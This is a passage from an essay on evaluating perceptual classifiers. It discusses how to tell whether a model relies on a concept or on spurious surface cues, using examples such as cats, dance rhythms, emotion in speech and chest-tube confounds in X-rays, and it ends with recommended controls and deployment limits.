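
The comparison mixes two questions, whether a pattern is real and whether it has anything to do with cats. Even a pattern that comes from cats, and not from how people collected the photographs, isn't necessarily part of what people mean by the word "cat". DNA is excellent evidence that an animal is a cat, but it plays no part in how most people recognise one. A classifier would likewise be detecting cats if it relied on a pattern from cats that people don't use.

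Buckner accepts that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than of people, so human failings don't determine what we should expect of a product. For example, a hospital system may apply the same faulty rule to every patient, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes.

### Reliability in use

Another view is that a model only needs to be reliable in its intended use, so a user who gets correct answers doesn't need to know whether it uses a concept. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example that supports this view. The brightness of the night doesn't affect the range of the tides, but someone could use it to predict the tides fairly well because both depend on the phase of the moon.

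A cue may stop working. The moon's phase will keep the two correlated, but nothing comparable keeps pneumonia correlated with a hospital's metal markers. We can't judge whether past accuracy will last without knowing roughly what it depends on. Bell and Wang point out that researchers who want a cue to "generalise" rarely specify which new data it should work on. Photographs from another city are a much easier test than photographs from another continent, and no useful rule works on every possible dataset.

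Reliability is the right standard for deciding whether to use a classifier, but a single average doesn't establish it. Suppose a detector finds 99% of collapsed lungs in patients who already have a chest tube and 59% in patients who don't. If 90% of the patients with collapsed lungs in the test set have tubes, the detector finds 95% of the collapsed lungs overall. In an emergency department where only 10% of such patients have tubes, it would find 63%. Someone who knew that the detector relied on tubes could have predicted the drop.

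### When a surface cue is legitimate

Bell and Wang examined 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation "spurious". The most common reason was that the correlation doesn't hold on new data (44%). Other reasons were that it is irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%) and that a person wouldn't use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason, and only 4% used a causal definition.

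These objections require different evidence. For the hospital markers, X-rays from other hospitals can show whether the cue still works, and a comparison with radiologists can show whether people use it. Accuracy scores can't show whether the cue is relevant, because that depends on what "pneumonia" means.

A cue's legitimacy depends on why it accompanies the label and on what the user wants to know:

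| Cue | Label | Why they go together | When to accept the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pattern of roofs and streets | "residential area" | The pattern is much of what the label means | Wherever residential areas look like this |
| Exact frequencies and timing of peaks in the sound | a particular recording | The label names that recording | When identifying a recording |
| Fur | "cat" | Most cats have it | In most photographs, but not of hairless cats |
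| Chest tube | "collapsed lung" | Doctors insert it as treatment | When counting treated cases, not when looking for new ones |
| Microphone hum | "depressed" | Researchers recorded patients on different equipment | Never |

The second row describes Shazam, an app that identifies songs by matching such peaks against a database. Sturm uses it as an example of a well-defined use case. The app doesn't need a concept of melody or genre, because its users only want to know which recording is playing.

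The hum is different because using the same microphone for everyone would remove it without making the patients any less ill. A suspected confound isn't legitimate evidence if better data collection would remove its link to the label without changing what the label refers to.

### Evidence for each claim

"The model uses the concept" can mean that its internal activity contains the concept, that its answers depend on the concept, or that it applies the label to the same cases people do.

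| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A probe identifies the concept in inputs where surface cues can't give it away | The information never reaches the network, or two inputs that differ only in the concept produce the same activity |
| Dependence | Changing only the concept changes the answer, and equally strong irrelevant changes do not | The answer stays the same when only the concept changes |
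| Agreement | The model matches people about as well as they match each other, including where surface cues mislead | The model consistently disagrees with people about some kind of case that the claim covers |

A failed probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the information may take a form that the probe can't detect. A classifier can use both a concept and a surface cue, so evidence that its answer depends on the cue rules out only the claim that it uses the concept alone. Anyone who claims that a classifier agrees with people should specify which people. Bell and Wang note that some findings about visual perception differ substantially between societies, so "as people do" may describe only the group that took part.

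### "Cat", "waltz" and "angry"

One example is the label "cat" in a ResNet-50 with standard training. Probes found information about shape in the model's activity, but its answers depended heavily on small fragments of the picture, and it usually followed texture when texture and shape disagreed. Its labels usually match people's on ordinary photographs, but not on pictures of cats with elephant skin. It is fair to say that the model labels ordinary photographs of cats correctly, mostly from local features. A stronger claim is justified for the models that did best on the visual anagrams, because they could also use the arrangement of an animal's parts.

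Whether a model's answer counts as correct depends partly on how the images are labelled and scored. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's photographs have several plausible labels, although only one counts. Under top-five scoring, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a miniature schnauzer is marked correct. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, along with a mailbox and a street sign that are also in the picture, is marked wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is better evidence of how models rank by accuracy than of how accurate they will be elsewhere.

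The evidence supports saying that the ballroom classifiers predict a website's dance categories, partly from tempo. To support the claim that they recognise waltz rhythm, researchers could record the same instruments playing several rhythms over the same range of tempos. They could then change a piece from three beats in a bar to four without altering its tempo. If the claim is right, the label should change with the rhythm but not with tempo alone. Agreement on broader musical labels may be hard to establish. Sturm and Flexer cite a study in which people sorted songs into 19 genres with accuracy ranging from 26% to 71%.

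"Angry" can refer to what a person feels, how they sound or what their words express, so the first step is to decide which meaning the label has. Recordings of actors can support a claim about how people sound, but not about what they feel. A good test of whether a classifier depends on tone of voice would have the same person say the same sentence in different tones into the same microphone, then say different sentences in the same tone. Matching the loudness of the clips would show whether the classifier uses any other sign of anger. On the neutral sentences in the LISTEN benchmark, the weakest audio language model did no better than always giving the most common answer, so this result doesn't support the claim that the model detects emotion from tone of voice.

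### Wording, controls and restrictions

*EvalSafetyGap* recommends that researchers state what a score is meant to show, the population it covers, how they ran the test and what decision the score should inform. The advice is about language models but applies equally well to perceptual classifiers. A description of an imaginary anger classifier might read: "For actors speaking English in a studio, the label 'angry' matched most listeners' judgement in 84 of 100 clips. Nobody has tested the classifier on telephone calls or spontaneous speech." This is less impressive than "detects anger", but a call centre could learn from it that the test didn't cover its callers.

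The evidence in earlier sections suggests which controls to report:

- **A classifier that has only the suspected cue**, such as tempo, age, silence or a transcript. If it does nearly as well as the full model, the score is weak evidence for the concept.
- **A test that changes the cue in the finished model's inputs.** This shows whether the model takes an available shortcut.
- **Separate scores for the cases where the cue misleads**, with the number of cases.
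- **Results from repeated training runs or data splits.** In Sturm and Flexer's experiment, one type of classifier beat another on the first split, but over 1,000 splits it won only about three times in five.
- **People's scores under stated conditions**, including how long they saw or heard each input and which answers they could give. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that claims about how models compare with people depend on measuring the people rigorously too.

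Basic precautions are still uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) advises researchers to check whether a trained model responds to appropriate features. An attribution map is a reasonable first step, but the planted hospital tags showed how misleading a map can be without a follow-up test.

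If a classifier depends on a confound, its developers should collect better data before anyone uses it on new people. If it depends on a real but limited cue, they can restrict it to cases where the cue works. The chest-tube detector could help a hospital count past cases, but it shouldn't decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. If nobody knows what a classifier depends on, it is safest to use it only where someone has tested it, and to retest it whenever the equipment or the mix of patients changes.

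Using a classifier can also change the behaviour it measures. Buckner gives credit scores and step counts as examples of numbers that people pursue at the expense of what those numbers were meant to measure. If a call centre penalised staff whenever software labelled them "angry", and the software relied on loudness, the staff would soon learn to speak quietly. The number of "angry" calls would fall even if the staff were just as angry, and the classifier's original test results would no longer show how well it performs.
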